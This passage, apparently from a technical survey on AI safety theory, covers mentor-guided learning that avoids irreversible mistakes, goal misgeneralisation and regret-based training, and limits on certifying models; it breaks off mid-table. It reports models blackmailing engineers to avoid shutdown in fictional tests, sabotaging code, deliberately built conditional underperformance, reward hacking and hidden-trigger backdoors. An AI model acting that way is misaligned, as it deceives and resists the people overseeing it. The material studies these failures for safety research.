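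Plaut and colleagues prove that total regret and the share of rounds in which the agent queries its mentor both approach zero if inputs are fully adversarial and the policy class has finite Littlestone dimension, or if the adversary is smoothed and the class has finite VC dimension. Like a decision maker following expert advice, their agent keeps a weight for each of a finite set of candidate policies. To keep mistakes rare, it updates these weights by querying the mentor in randomly chosen rounds. To limit the harm from each mistake, it also queries the mentor whenever a policy selects an action that the mentor has not taken on any similar input.

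Finite Littlestone dimension is sufficient but not always necessary. The 2024 paper also gives an algorithm that learns threshold rules from a mentor when inputs are fully adversarial. It divides the line into short intervals, asks the mentor once in each, and splits an interval in half when many inputs land there. The halving adversary can still force mistakes, but its inputs get ever closer to ones whose answers the agent knows, and local generalisation keeps the losses from mistakes there small. For a million rounds and L = 1, one choice of settings limits total regret to 0.4% and questions to 16% of rounds. The paper leaves open whether finite VC dimension is always enough against fully adversarial inputs.

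Another intermediate case mixes random and adversarial inputs. In *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026) let an adversary insert any number of inputs into a random stream. The learner may decline to answer, without penalty if the input was inserted. If it knows the distribution of the genuine inputs, finite VC dimension is enough. For threshold rules over a million rounds, the learner makes at most 48 mistakes and declines at most two genuine inputs on average. If it doesn't know the distribution, and the adversary fixes its insertions in advance, the best balance is roughly 1,000 mistakes and 1,000 declined genuine inputs. But these results count mistakes without limiting the harm from each one, so they provide little assurance if one mistake could be fatal.

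### When actions change what comes next

In the 2024 model, catastrophe is the only lasting effect of an action, and avoiding it is the agent's only aim. The 2025 paper covers decision processes with irreversible moves and infinitely many states, where the agent must also earn rewards. It compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the same state and then follows their own path. If the first step earns nothing, an agent that goes to Hell while the mentor goes to Heaven therefore has a regret of T − 1.

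The proof turns an ordinary learning algorithm into one for this harder problem through three reductions, each of which uses the solution of one problem to solve the next:

1. From constant feedback to occasional feedback. The agent asks the mentor in k randomly chosen rounds on average and runs the ordinary algorithm on those rounds alone. This multiplies the limit on its mistakes by T/k.
2. From few mistakes to little danger. The agent follows the algorithm only if the mentor has taken the proposed action in some state within a distance ε, and otherwise asks. Each remaining mistake then adds at most Lε to the chance of catastrophe.
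3. From little danger to high reward. The same agent, unchanged, has a regret of at most T + 1 times its total in step 2. A mistake can harm the agent by leading it to states that the mentor would have avoided, but the loss is at most one point for each remaining step.

The strength of the final guarantee follows from these steps. Let n be the number of dimensions needed to describe a state, and let s be T^(1/(2n+2)). The paper sets k to T/s and ε to 1/s². Leaving out constants and logarithms, the agent makes about s mistakes, and each adds about 1/s² to the danger, for a total of 1/s. Multiplying by T gives a regret of T/s, or T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), which is the bound in the theorem. The number of questions grows at the same rate as the regret.

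### The cost of many dimensions

Since the exponent is below 1, average regret approaches zero, but very slowly when n is large. For n = 10 the exponent is 21/22, and a million steps give 1,000,000^(21/22), or about 534,000. The table again leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Dimensions | Exponent | Limit on regret after a million steps | Steps until the limit is 1% of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
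| 1 | 3/4 | 32,000 | 10^8 |
| 2 | 5/6 | 100,000 | 10^12 |
| 5 | 11/12 | 316,000 | 10^24 |
| 10 | 21/22 | 534,000 | 10^44 |
| 100 | 201/202 | 934,000 | 10^404 |

With ten dimensions, the agent could lose more than half of the million points available and ask for help in about half of all steps. The figure for lost points leaves out a factor of log T, which is about 14 here. Including it raises the limit on regret above a million, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent will keep any points. A real agent might still do far better than the limit.

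The difficulty comes from having to cover the space of possible states with examples. In the ten-dimensional case, a state counts as familiar if it is within about 0.28 of an earlier question, and covering a cube with sides of 1 at that spacing takes on the order of 285,000 questions. Plaut and colleagues point out that Ortner and Ryabko found exactly the same exponent in 2012 for a similar problem in which every error is recoverable, so irreversibility does not cause the difficulty. Plaut and colleagues suggest giving the agent a set of examples before it starts, so that it would not have to cover the whole space by asking questions.

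### Reasoning about possible worlds

A Bayesian agent starts with a list of hypotheses about the world, gives each a probability and updates the probabilities as evidence comes in. This method avoids measuring distances between states.

Kosoy's agent has a finite number N of hypotheses, each describing both how the world works and how an advisor behaves. It repeatedly picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best plan under that hypothesis for a while. It discards hypotheses that become improbable enough. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If not, the action might lead to a trap, so the agent lets the advisor act instead.

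The advisor must be "sane", which means that they never enter a trap and have at least a small chance of taking the best action. Where no action is dangerous, even an advisor who acts at random is sane, and the agent can still learn to act almost optimally. Plaut and colleagues, by comparison, guarantee only that an agent will do about as well as its mentor.

Kosoy's limit on average regret shrinks with the fourth root of the time horizon, whatever the number of dimensions. A horizon of a million steps multiplies the limit by about 0.03. But a guarantee that covers every hypothesis also contains a factor of N^1.5, where N is the number of hypotheses. With just ten hypotheses that factor is about 32, which cancels the gain. Leaving out the remaining factors, the limit falls to 1% at about 10^14 steps, far fewer than the 10^44 in the table but still a great many. Part of the dependence on N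 comes from moving from the random assumption to the adversarial one. The main theorem limits regret averaged over all N hypotheses, and a single hypothesis could account for all of that regret, so the worst case can be N times the average.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, allow an infinite list of hypotheses, which can include every world a computer could simulate. Their agent keeps only the most probable hypotheses, enough to account for a share β of its belief, such as 95%. It then chooses the policy with the best worst case among them, as if an adversary picked which one was true. It asks a mentor when the mentor seems likely to do much better, or when its own worst case is as bad as possible.

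In the long run, the agent does at least as well as its mentor would from the same point, and its chance of asking falls to zero. It also tends to avoid doing anything unprecedented, even if nobody has told it what to avoid. Take an event E that has never happened, and a hypothesis that matches the real world except that all rewards stop forever once E occurs. No observation so far can count against this hypothesis, so its probability keeps the same ratio c to that of the true world. If β is high enough, the agent always takes it into account and so won't cause E. The probability that it never causes E for the first time is at least

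1 − (1 − β)/(c × w),

where w is the probability that the agent first gave to the true world. If c and w are both 1 in 1,000, limiting the risk to 1% requires β = 0.99999999. The mentor could still cause E, however.

A pessimistic agent can do more than imitate its mentor. In one example, the mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, although heads gives twice the reward. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time, whatever the value of β.

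This agent is so general that nobody could run it, except with a very simple list of hypotheses. Cohen and Hutter also give no limit on regret after a finite number of steps, and note that traps make such a limit impossible in general environments. Their performance guarantee compares the agent with the mentor starting from the agent's current situation, so an agent that had already fallen into a trap could still meet it. Protection against traps has to come from the result about unprecedented events.

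### What still has to be benign

All the mentor-based guarantees assume a competent mentor. A mentor with a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe at each step has about a 0.005% chance of getting through a million steps, so an agent that never survives has almost no regret relative to the mentor. But the mentor does not have to recognise danger in someone else's plans. Cohen and Hutter warn that a supervisor who watches and intervenes may miss a series of actions that leads to disaster, even if the supervisor would never take those actions.

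*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) removes the mentor and lets the agent abstain instead. The agent can either abstain and receive 0 or follow an existing policy that works on familiar inputs. Following the policy earns at most 1, but the possible losses have no limit. The agent acts only on inputs close enough to familiar ones, and stops where experience shows that acting does harm. Its average regret approaches zero if inputs are drawn independently from one fixed distribution.

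This replaces the mentor with two other benign assumptions, that abstaining is always safe and that no adversary chooses the inputs. The first can fail, since a car travelling at speed may have no safe way to do nothing. Even with random inputs, an agent that always acts in its first round can have infinite expected regret if the inputs' distance from familiar ones is so heavy-tailed that its average is infinite. If all inputs are very unfamiliar, no algorithm can guarantee low regret, because the agent cannot find out whether acting is worthwhile without risking a disaster. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) draws a similar conclusion about distribution shift, the difference between the situations in training and those in use. A guarantee that covers every possible shift needs either assumptions about the structure of the problem or an agent that sometimes declines to act.

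Safe transfer between similar states, or local generalisation, is just as important. Plaut and colleagues prove that without it, an agent that rarely asks its mentor for help is almost certain to fail, even when inputs are uniformly random and the policy class has finite VC dimension. In their proof, inputs are points on a line, the mentor acts differently in one hidden section of it, and a single mistake is fatal. With a million rounds, 1,000 questions and about 32,000 sections, the agent has only about a 3% chance of asking in that section, but about 32 inputs will land there.

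Whether transfer is safe depends on how the agent represents its situation. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray usually carry similar risks, but if the risk jumps at 3 mm, a representation that treats size as an ordinary measurement would make the two look more alike than they are. The agent doesn't need to know L or understand the representation, but it must measure distances perfectly. The 2025 paper compares this requirement to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has yet built. An adversary who can make a dangerous input look familiar would keep the agent from asking for help.

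Finally, the agent has to know a limited class of policies that includes the mentor's. If the class is unlimited, the negative result with the coin tosses applies. If it is limited but leaves out the mentor's policy, the agent may keep proposing wrong actions for a fixed share of inputs. When a wrong action looks unfamiliar, the agent asks the mentor, so it may never become self-sufficient. When it looks familiar, the agent takes it, and the theorem no longer limits how often that happens. The Bayesian methods fail in a similar way if the true world is missing from the list of hypotheses. In Cohen and Hutter's formula, w is then zero, and no degree of pessimism below 100% gives any guarantee.

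## Training on typical situations or on the ones that expose failure

Developers can avoid many irreversible mistakes by training an agent in a simulator, where they can restart it after a crash. They then have to choose which situations it practises on. A poor choice can teach the agent the wrong goal, even if every reward it receives is correct.

Suppose a mouse learns to find cheese in simulated mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner. The mouse earns a reward only for reaching the cheese, but "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" lead to the same behaviour in nearly every maze. If it has learned to go to the corner, it will run skilfully to an empty corner when the cheese is somewhere else. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains capable in new situations but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. The agent that went right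 whether or not the coin was there had the same problem.

Language models can make this kind of mistake too. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), the correct answer to the multiple-choice questions used in training was always A, and the models learned to choose an answer by its position.

### Mazes that tell two goals apart

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, set out when this can happen. They call each specific maze a level, and they score the agent's return in it from 0 to 1. They compare the true goal (the cheese) with a proxy goal (the corner) and define two kinds of level:

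- In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal.
- In a distinguishing level, some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best return under the true goal.

Goal misgeneralisation is most worrying when the share of distinguishing levels is close to 0 in training and close to 1 in use.

The standard training method, domain randomisation, trains the agent to maximise its average return on levels drawn from a fixed distribution. This applies the random assumption to training. Real training rarely finds the best possible policy, so the theorems assume that it may stop at any policy within ε of the best.

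The first theorem covers this method. If α is no greater than ε, training could stop at a policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere and loses more than βC on average in use. The proof uses a policy that always does what is best for the proxy goal and loses more than C in each distinguishing level by doing so. It loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in the others, so its average loss in training is at most α. For example, if one training maze in 1,000 is distinguishing, a policy that ignores the cheese loses at most 0.001 on average in training. If every maze in use is distinguishing and C is 0.9, the same policy loses more than 0.9 on average in use.

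An average loss of ε in training allows an average loss of up to ε/α in the distinguishing levels, so the danger does not disappear as soon as α exceeds ε. The table shows the limit ε/α for ε = 0.01.

| Share of distinguishing levels in training | Largest possible average loss in those levels |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.02 |
| 10% | 0.1 |
| 2% | 0.5 |
| 1% or less | 1 |

The second theorem replaces the average-case assumption with the adversarial one, in which an adversary picks the levels where the agent has the most regret. Training minimises this worst-case regret. Any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum also has an average return in use within ε of the best, whatever the mix of levels.

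The proof relies on the agent seeing which level it is in. A single policy can then do the best thing in every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is 0. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε in each level, and so on average over any mix of levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that any policy within ε of the best under every mix has a worst-case regret of at most ε. If the adversary finds levels whose regret falls short of the worst case by some amount, the bound on regret grows by that amount.

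The second result relies mostly on the assumption that training succeeds, so it is less surprising than it may look. Getting within 0.01 of the best in the worst level is much harder than getting within 0.01 on average. The theorem shows that the worst-level target is the right one if the mix of levels in use is unknown, but it doesn't show that any training method can reach it.

### Which goal does the agent learn?

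The first theorem shows only that training can produce the wrong goal. Whether it does depends on what the agent finds easy to learn. In one experiment by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, a mouse looked for cheese that was usually on a dish. The mouse saw the maze as several layers, one of which showed the cheese. When one layer showed the dish, domain randomisation was fairly reliable even if few training levels separated the cheese from the dish. Repeating the dish in more layers made the mouse much more likely to learn to go to the dish, although the rewards had not changed.

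Brown and Young (2026) studied such preferences in more detail in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape, then offered each agent a choice between two objects in 276 new environments. They could predict which object an agent would choose more often in about 90% of the pairs held back for testing by giving each object a single score for that agent. So the agents behaved fairly consistently in situations where training had not determined which object to choose.

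Shape usually influenced the agents' goals more than colour did. Agents trained on a second goal still favoured features of the first, and reversing the order of two goals that shared a feature could change what an agent ended up pursuing. Developers may therefore be able to predict some wrong goals in advance, though nobody knows how well findings from small maze agents apply to large models.

### Three grid worlds

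Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both training aims in three simple worlds. In the third, the mouse collects keys and earns rewards by opening chests with them. Training levels usually have few keys and many chests, so collecting every key is sensible. In levels with many keys and few chests, a mouse that has come to value keys wastes time collecting ones it can't use.

| World | Usual training level | Test level | Share of distinguishing levels that domain randomisation needed |
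|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese anywhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish apart | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

The share of distinguishing levels in training ranged from 0.00001 to 0.1, with 0 and 1 for comparison. When the share was below those in the table, agents trained by domain randomisation still did well in the usual levels but pursued the proxy goal in the test levels. In the earlier coin game, 2% was enough, so the share needed varies from game to game.

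The experiments compared domain randomisation with two methods from unsupervised environment design, in which an adversary keeps changing the training levels to target the agent's current weaknesses. Robust prioritised level replay draws new levels from the same distribution as domain randomisation, estimates the agent's regret in each, stores those with the highest regret, and trains the agent only on the stored levels. ACCEL also makes small random changes to stored levels, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point, and keeps the changed levels that produce high regret. In the main experiments, these changes could not turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one.

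Calculating regret requires knowing the best possible return in a level. The researchers tried finding it with an algorithm that solved each maze exactly, and also tried using the highest return the agent had ever achieved in that level, which is all that developers would usually have in practice.

Regret-based training generally did better than domain randomisation. In Cheese in the Corner, both regret-based methods worked with a 1% share of distinguishing mazes, however regret was calculated. ACCEL with exact regret worked in all three worlds at every positive share tested. At the lowest share, domain randomisation would have drawn only about 16 distinguishing mazes out of 1.6 million in Cheese in the Corner. It does not keep a maze after training on it, whereas ACCEL can store a rare maze and fill its collection with variations of it.

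Training for longer with domain randomisation did not close the gap. In Cheese on a Dish, domain randomisation with 1.5 billion steps still did worse at the lowest shares than most of the regret-based methods with 200 million. For the same number of steps, regret-based methods took about twice as much computing time because they also had to evaluate new levels, but that is much less than the extra time given to domain randomisation.

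The main failure was in Keys and Chests, where ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than domain randomisation. When chests are scarce, an agent rarely gets a high return by chance, so its best result so far can be far below what is possible. The estimated regret is then too low in the levels that would reveal the problem. ACCEL made this worse by creating variations of the levels that the estimate wrongly favoured. Some agents that did well on average still failed to fetch the cheese at certain positions in the maze.

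### Why not minimise the worst return?

Unlike an adversary that looks for high regret, one that looks for the levels where the agent scores lowest benefits from choosing unsolvable levels, such as a maze in which walls surround the cheese.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried the simpler aim in Cheese in the Corner. For most training distributions, around 80% of the levels in the adversary's collection were impossible, compared with about 18% of randomly drawn mazes with the cheese in the corner. The resulting agents failed even in ordinary mazes.

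The same problem affects newer systems. In *COvolve* (Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), the language model GPT-5.2 writes both the training environments and the programs that act in them, for maze, navigation and driving tasks. It proposes several changes to an environment and keeps the version in which the current mix of programs does worst. Because this rewards impossible environments, the maze tasks need handwritten checks that a solution exists. Sygkounas and colleagues suggest using regret in future work to avoid unsolvable environments.

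Regret can still favour levels that are possible but much too hard. An agent that never solves a maze has the highest possible regret there, but may learn nothing from trying because no attempt earns a reward. *From Trainee to Trainer* (2026), in which a language model redesigns its own training environments, likewise warns that making them as difficult as possible can remove the signal the model learns from. The imperfect estimate based on past returns helps here because it assigns zero regret to any level where the agent has never scored, so the adversary passes over that level.

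Regret also does not measure harm directly, as Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026). Suppose doing nothing is worth 0 in two situations. In the first, an agent scores 40 when the maximum is 100. In the second, it scores −40 when the maximum is 10. Its regret is 60 in the first situation, where it does some good, and 50 in the second, where it does damage. An adversary that maximizes regret would therefore train the agent on the first.

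Marklund and colleagues propose comparing an agent's performance with what would happen if nobody deployed it. They measure how bad a loss is by how far it falls from that baseline towards the value of a world unrelated to human preferences, which would lack the benefits of past human work. This would distinguish a robot that breaks a vase from one that undoes centuries of progress. The proposal is a definition and not a training method, but it captures a difference that low regret misses unless regret is close to zero.

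### When regret-based training stalls

The second theorem assumes that the agent can see which level it is in. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of what can go wrong when it can't. Two T-shaped mazes look the same to the agent, but the goal is on the left in one and on the right in the other. The agent scores 1 for the correct turn and −1 for the wrong one. Its best strategy is to toss a coin, which gives an average score of 0. An agent that knew where the goal was would score 1, so the regret is 1 in both mazes and training can't lower it.

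Suppose the adversary can also choose ordinary mazes, where reaching the goal earns 0.9 and failing earns nothing, so regret is at most 0.9. The adversary therefore keeps choosing the T-shaped mazes, where the agent has nothing left to learn, and the agent may never learn to solve the ordinary ones. An agent that never learns them still fully satisfies the aim, because its worst-case regret is as low as possible.

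Abdel Sadek and colleagues' theorem allows for this by adding a term to the guarantee, equal to the smallest possible worst-case regret over all levels minus the smallest possible regret in the levels the agent meets in use. If the agent will meet only ordinary mazes in use, the term is 1 − 0 = 1. The theorem then guarantees a score within about 1 of the best, so it guarantees nothing when the best score is 0.9.

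Beukman and colleagues confirmed the effect in a game with 64 levers, one of which is correct. The agent gains 1 point for the correct lever and loses 1 for any other when the answer is visible, and gains or loses 10 when it is hidden. Guessing at random has a regret of about 19.7 when the answer is hidden, compared with at most 2 for any choice when it is visible. Regret-based training spent nearly all its time on games with hidden answers, and the agent ended up choosing more or less at random even when it could see the correct lever.

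A solution called ReMiDi trains the agent in stages. Once the agent has reached the lowest possible worst-case regret, ReMiDi fixes how the agent responds to anything it might observe in the worst levels. It then removes those levels, minimises the worst regret among the rest, and repeats the process. This keeps the original guarantee and can only improve the worst result among the remaining levels. In the lever game, the agent learned to choose correctly whenever it could see the answer.

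ReMiDi requires checking whether the agent could have made the same observations in an earlier level, which is easy in a small game but may be impractical elsewhere. Beukman and colleagues designed their tests to cause stalling, which they say has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. They expect stalling to matter more as environments become more complex and estimates of regret improve.

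### Can anyone build the revealing situations?

Developers can use regret-based training without knowing which wrong goal the agent might learn, but the adversary must be able to produce levels in which that goal and the intended one lead to different behaviour. The second theorem covers every mix of levels in a stated set, but it does not cover situations outside that set.

In the grid worlds, when no training level was distinguishing, the methods in the main experiments had no such levels to find or copy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues then allowed ACCEL to move the cheese freely, and it prevented goal misgeneralisation even though the original distribution contained no distinguishing levels. But someone had to build a tool that could move the cheese. That is easy in a maze with few movable parts, and much harder when developers do not know which features of the world might matter.

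The adversary may not need access to every revealing situation. In another experiment, the distinguishing levels used in training had the cheese only in a limited area around the corner, while the tests placed it anywhere. Regret-based training sometimes produced agents that passed these tests, whereas domain randomisation did badly whatever the size of the area. This result is encouraging, but the theorem does not guarantee success on tests outside the training set.

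Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built language models for which this premise is especially hard to meet. They first trained a small model to answer either as "Alice", who answers questions marked A and refuses those marked B, or as "Bob", who does the opposite. The questions were otherwise identical. They then gave the model reinforcement learning on questions marked A alone. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on those questions but fell from 40% to zero on questions marked B. The model retained the ability to answer questions marked B, but training had selected Alice, whose refusals on them never lowered the reward.

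A further experiment used tasks marked with years from 2024 to 2027. Training on tasks marked 2025 improved the model's performance on those tasks, but it still underperformed on tasks marked 2026 and 2027. More training on tasks marked 2026 did not fix the underperformance on tasks marked 2027. An adversary could expose this model's failure by marking a task with a later year. A more capable model might recognise the date from real events, which developers cannot include in training before they happen. Barzdukas and colleagues built the failure in deliberately, so the experiments show that it is possible, but not how often ordinary training would produce it.

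### Is the reward right where it matters?

The other premise is that the reward still favours the true goal in the rare levels that the adversary selects. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in such cases. If so, regret-based training can make matters worse, because it measures regret with the same faulty reward.

Suppose the reward for reaching the cheese is 1, but in one maze in 100,000 a software fault gives a reward of 10 for bumping into a wall. A mouse that ignores the wall and fetches the cheese has a regret of 9 in that maze, more than it could have in any normal one. The adversary will therefore keep choosing the faulty maze until the mouse learns to exploit the fault. Under domain randomisation, exploiting it would add only 0.00009 to the average return, so the mouse would probably never learn to do so. A search for situations that reveal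 a wrong goal can also find errors in the reward, so someone has to check which of the two it has found.

### Language models

Work on language models in 2026 has adopted several parts of this approach. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists adversarial design among the ways to build training environments for reasoning models. The adversarial methods differ in what the adversary can choose and what it tries to maximise, so calling a method "adversarial" does not mean that the second theorem applies to it.

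*Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training* (Zang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that directs training towards whichever data source a model currently handles worst. The worst source changed on average between 20 and 41 times per 1,000 steps, depending on the type of training. But the method chooses among sources that developers have fixed in advance. If only one example in 1,000 within a source separates the true goal from a proxy, choosing that source more often doesn't change the proportion within it. The "regret" in the title compares the loss on the worst source during training with the lowest such loss that any single model could achieve. The method itself selects for high loss, so it may favour a source on which no model could do well.

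*Actor-Curator* (2026) adapts the choice of training problems to the model, but it still aims for the highest average reward under a fixed distribution, so the first theorem's warning applies. *Loyal Agents* (2026) trains models against a language model that does not learn, so the opponent cannot adapt as the agent improves. *AdvSim2Real* (2026) uses an adaptive adversary to train web agents to withstand prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. This is closer to the grid-world approach, though resisting a known kind of attack is a narrower aim than learning the right goal.

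Developers also train on situations that people have found by hand and that expose failures. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) recall in *Teaching Claude Why* that models from across the industry sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Anthropic then trained its Claude models on stories in which AI characters in similar situations behave well and explain their reasons. According to The Next Web (2026), every Claude model since October 2025 has scored zero for blackmail on the original test.

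That result concerns situations the developers already knew about. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) went on to report four more kinds of failure in leading industry models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. These cases show that the first set of scenarios missed some kinds of failure, though they do not establish that the models had learned a wrong goal.

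Another option is to influence which goal a model learns when its training examples fit more than one. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing their intended behaviour before the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on. The method also substantially reduced misaligned behaviour in agents. Developers can use it without building situations where the possible goals would lead to different behaviour, but they still need such situations to check which goal the model has learned.

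## What can be certified about a finished model

After training a model, developers have to decide what they can truthfully claim about it. They might claim that it is safe on every input, that it is safe on typical inputs, or that it fails at a known low rate. Each claim needs a different kind of evidence. In the table, ℓ(π, x) is 1 if the model π fails on input x and 0 otherwise.

| Claim | In symbols | What could establish it |
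|---|---|---|
| Safe on every input | max ℓ(π, x) = 0 over a stated set S | A proof |
| Safe on typical inputs | E[ℓ(π, x)] is below some limit, with x from D | Random tests |
| Fails at a known low rate | E[ℓ(π, x)] is close to a stated value, perhaps one in a trillion | An analysis of the network itself |

### Safe on every input

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, lists three properties that people might want from a procedure for certifying models. A sound procedure never certifies a misaligned model, a complete one never rejects an aligned model, and a tractable one's running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. Agarwal gives two separate arguments that no procedure can have all three.

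One reason it is hard to certify a finished model is computational. Many neural networks consist of ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative and pass it on unchanged when it is positive. Checking even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete, so a method that was fast for every network would also give a fast way to solve many other problems for which none is known. For systems that can run any computer program, Rice's theorem (1953) shows that no method, however slow, can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. Agarwal notes that this theorem does not strictly apply to today's language models, because they have limited memory and numerical precision.

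Both results are about procedures that must work for every model in a large class. Certifying one particular model may be much easier. For example, Rice's theorem implies that no procedure can tell for every program whether it sorts lists correctly, yet programmers have proved particular sorting programs correct.

A tiny network from Agarwal's own experiment shows the same thing. It has two inputs and 32 ReLU units, each either on or off, which allows about 4.3 billion conceivable on/off patterns. But each unit switches along a straight line in the plane of possible inputs, and 32 lines divide a plane into at most 529 regions. Within each region the output changes linearly, so its lowest value is at a corner, and a computer can check every corner almost instantly. The number of regions grows very quickly with the number of inputs, so nobody could check a large language model this way.

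Agarwal tried to certify that the output stayed at or above 0.5 throughout a square of inputs, using a faster and cruder method that carries a guaranteed range of values through the network. The method succeeded for boxes covering up to 49% of the square but was inconclusive for larger ones. The network was only 95% accurate on a grid of points, so it may actually break the rule somewhere, and the exact check would show whether it does.

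Agarwal's other reason is that a tractable procedure can run a model on only a limited number of inputs, and two models can agree on all of those but differ elsewhere. Suppose a model takes a number between 0 and 1, outputs 1 if the number is above a threshold θ, and counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Models with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 give the same answers at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. A sound procedure that tests only those nine numbers has to reject both models, including the aligned one, so it is not complete.

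This proof assumes that the procedure can run the model but not look inside it. Anyone who can read θ from the model's settings knows the answer at once. A procedure that can only run the model could still test the number 0.05, which settles every case except a threshold of exactly 0.05. Agarwal's numerical bound rules out this shortcut by letting an adversary place the cutoff for alignment after the procedure has chosen its tests. That setup is fair for testers who don't know which inputs matter, but it has little bearing on people who can inspect the network.

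### Tolerating a few errors

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) argues that accepting a small error rate does not help with certifying that a model is safe. The proof takes a logical formula with m yes-or-no variables and builds a policy that acts safely on exactly the inputs that make the formula true. The policy is safe on every input only if the formula is always true, and nobody knows a fast way to check that for every formula. The result still holds for any error tolerance below 2^−m, which is the error rate of a policy that fails on a single input.

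This hard region shrinks as the system grows, so a tolerance of one in a billion falls outside it for any sufficiently complex system, not inside it as Yao says. One in a billion is below 2^−m only if m is 29 or less, and a computer can then try every input, since there are at most about 537 million. For larger m the proof does not apply, and about three billion random tests would usually distinguish a perfect policy from one that fails on more than one in a billion inputs. That many tests may be expensive, but the number does not grow with m.

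Yao also claims that safe policies have zero volume among a network's possible settings, so training would almost never find one. The proof appears unsound. It assumes that a policy's margin of safety changes continuously with the settings. If so, any policy whose margin exceeds the required minimum is surrounded by other safe policies, which together have nonzero volume. In Yao's own experiment, 0.372% of 50,000 random policies met the safety threshold, a small but nonzero share.

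*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) extends the hardness results to finite systems, but adds that only some safety requirements are intractable to check. Developers could filter a model's inputs and outputs instead of certifying the model, but *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, such filtering also faces general computational limits.

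### Who chooses the worst case?

Programmers often use methods that perform badly in the worst case. Quicksort, a popular sorting method, is slow on a few lists but fast on nearly all others. Yao argues that capable AI systems are different because they are strong optimisers. A system with the wrong aims would look for edge cases, which would turn every deployment into a worst case, and it would get better at this as it became more capable.

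This is a good reason to want safety on every input, but not a reason to expect a model that is hard to check. In the hardness proofs, an adversary chooses the model, whereas Yao's optimiser chooses among the situations a model might meet. If a model has no failing input, no search will find one, and a proof that it has none remains valid however hard anyone looks.

If finding a failing input requires solving a very hard logical puzzle, a capable AI system looking for one has to solve the puzzle too. The exception is a failure that someone planted. Yao describes a policy with a hidden trigger that depends on a secret key, where ruling out the trigger is as hard as breaking a cipher. The hardness results are therefore most worrying when something has selected the model to be hard to check, so how much they matter depends on whether the model's failures are random or directed.

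### Proofs within a model of the world

Even a perfect proof about a network would not show that the network's actions have good effects. In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed Guaranteed Safe AI, which combines a mathematical model of the world, a statement of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that proves a limit on the risk. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, objects that the guarantee holds only if the world model and the statement of acceptable outcomes are right.

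If the chance of harm is at most p when the world model is right, and the chance that the world model is wrong is q, then the overall chance of harm is at most p + q. Even if a proof limits p to one in a billion, a 1% chance that the world model is wrong means the overall chance of harm can only be limited to about 1%. More computing power can reduce p, but reducing q requires better knowledge of the world. In the terms used earlier, the world model defines the set S.

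A world model can also become outdated. Großmann imagines an AI system that helps a drug company with work that everyone has good reason to consider harmless. Then a new disease appears and makes the same knowledge dangerous, though not because of any error in the original proof.

In November 2026, Großmann argued more broadly that general guarantees are unavailable even if people agree on exactly what an AI system should do. Verification is intractable in the worst case, monitors miss some harmful behaviour, and training optimises an imperfect proxy. Großmann accepts that narrow guarantees are possible under restricted conditions, and defends worst-case reasoning only as the right standard for a general guarantee. That is correct, but a developer who needs a guarantee for one model in one setting can accept the whole argument and still hope to get one.

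Großmann adds that near-perfect alignment may not be enough, since rare failures accumulate with use. The acceptable failure rate therefore depends on how often people use the system and how bad each failure is, which makes it more useful to know the actual rate. Failures can also spread, for instance if a faulty system copies itself. This objection is harder to answer, because a limit on the rate of first failures would then be a poor guide to the total damage.

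### Safe on typical inputs

Random testing avoids most of these difficulties because it only bounds how often a model fails. Suppose a model fails on a share p of inputs, and testers try n inputs chosen independently at random. The chance that they see no failures is (1 − p)^n, which is about 5% when p = 3/n. So if n tests produce no failures, the testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. This holds for a network of any size, and the testers don't need to understand how it works.

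| Tests without a failure | Limit on the failure rate | Expected failures this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
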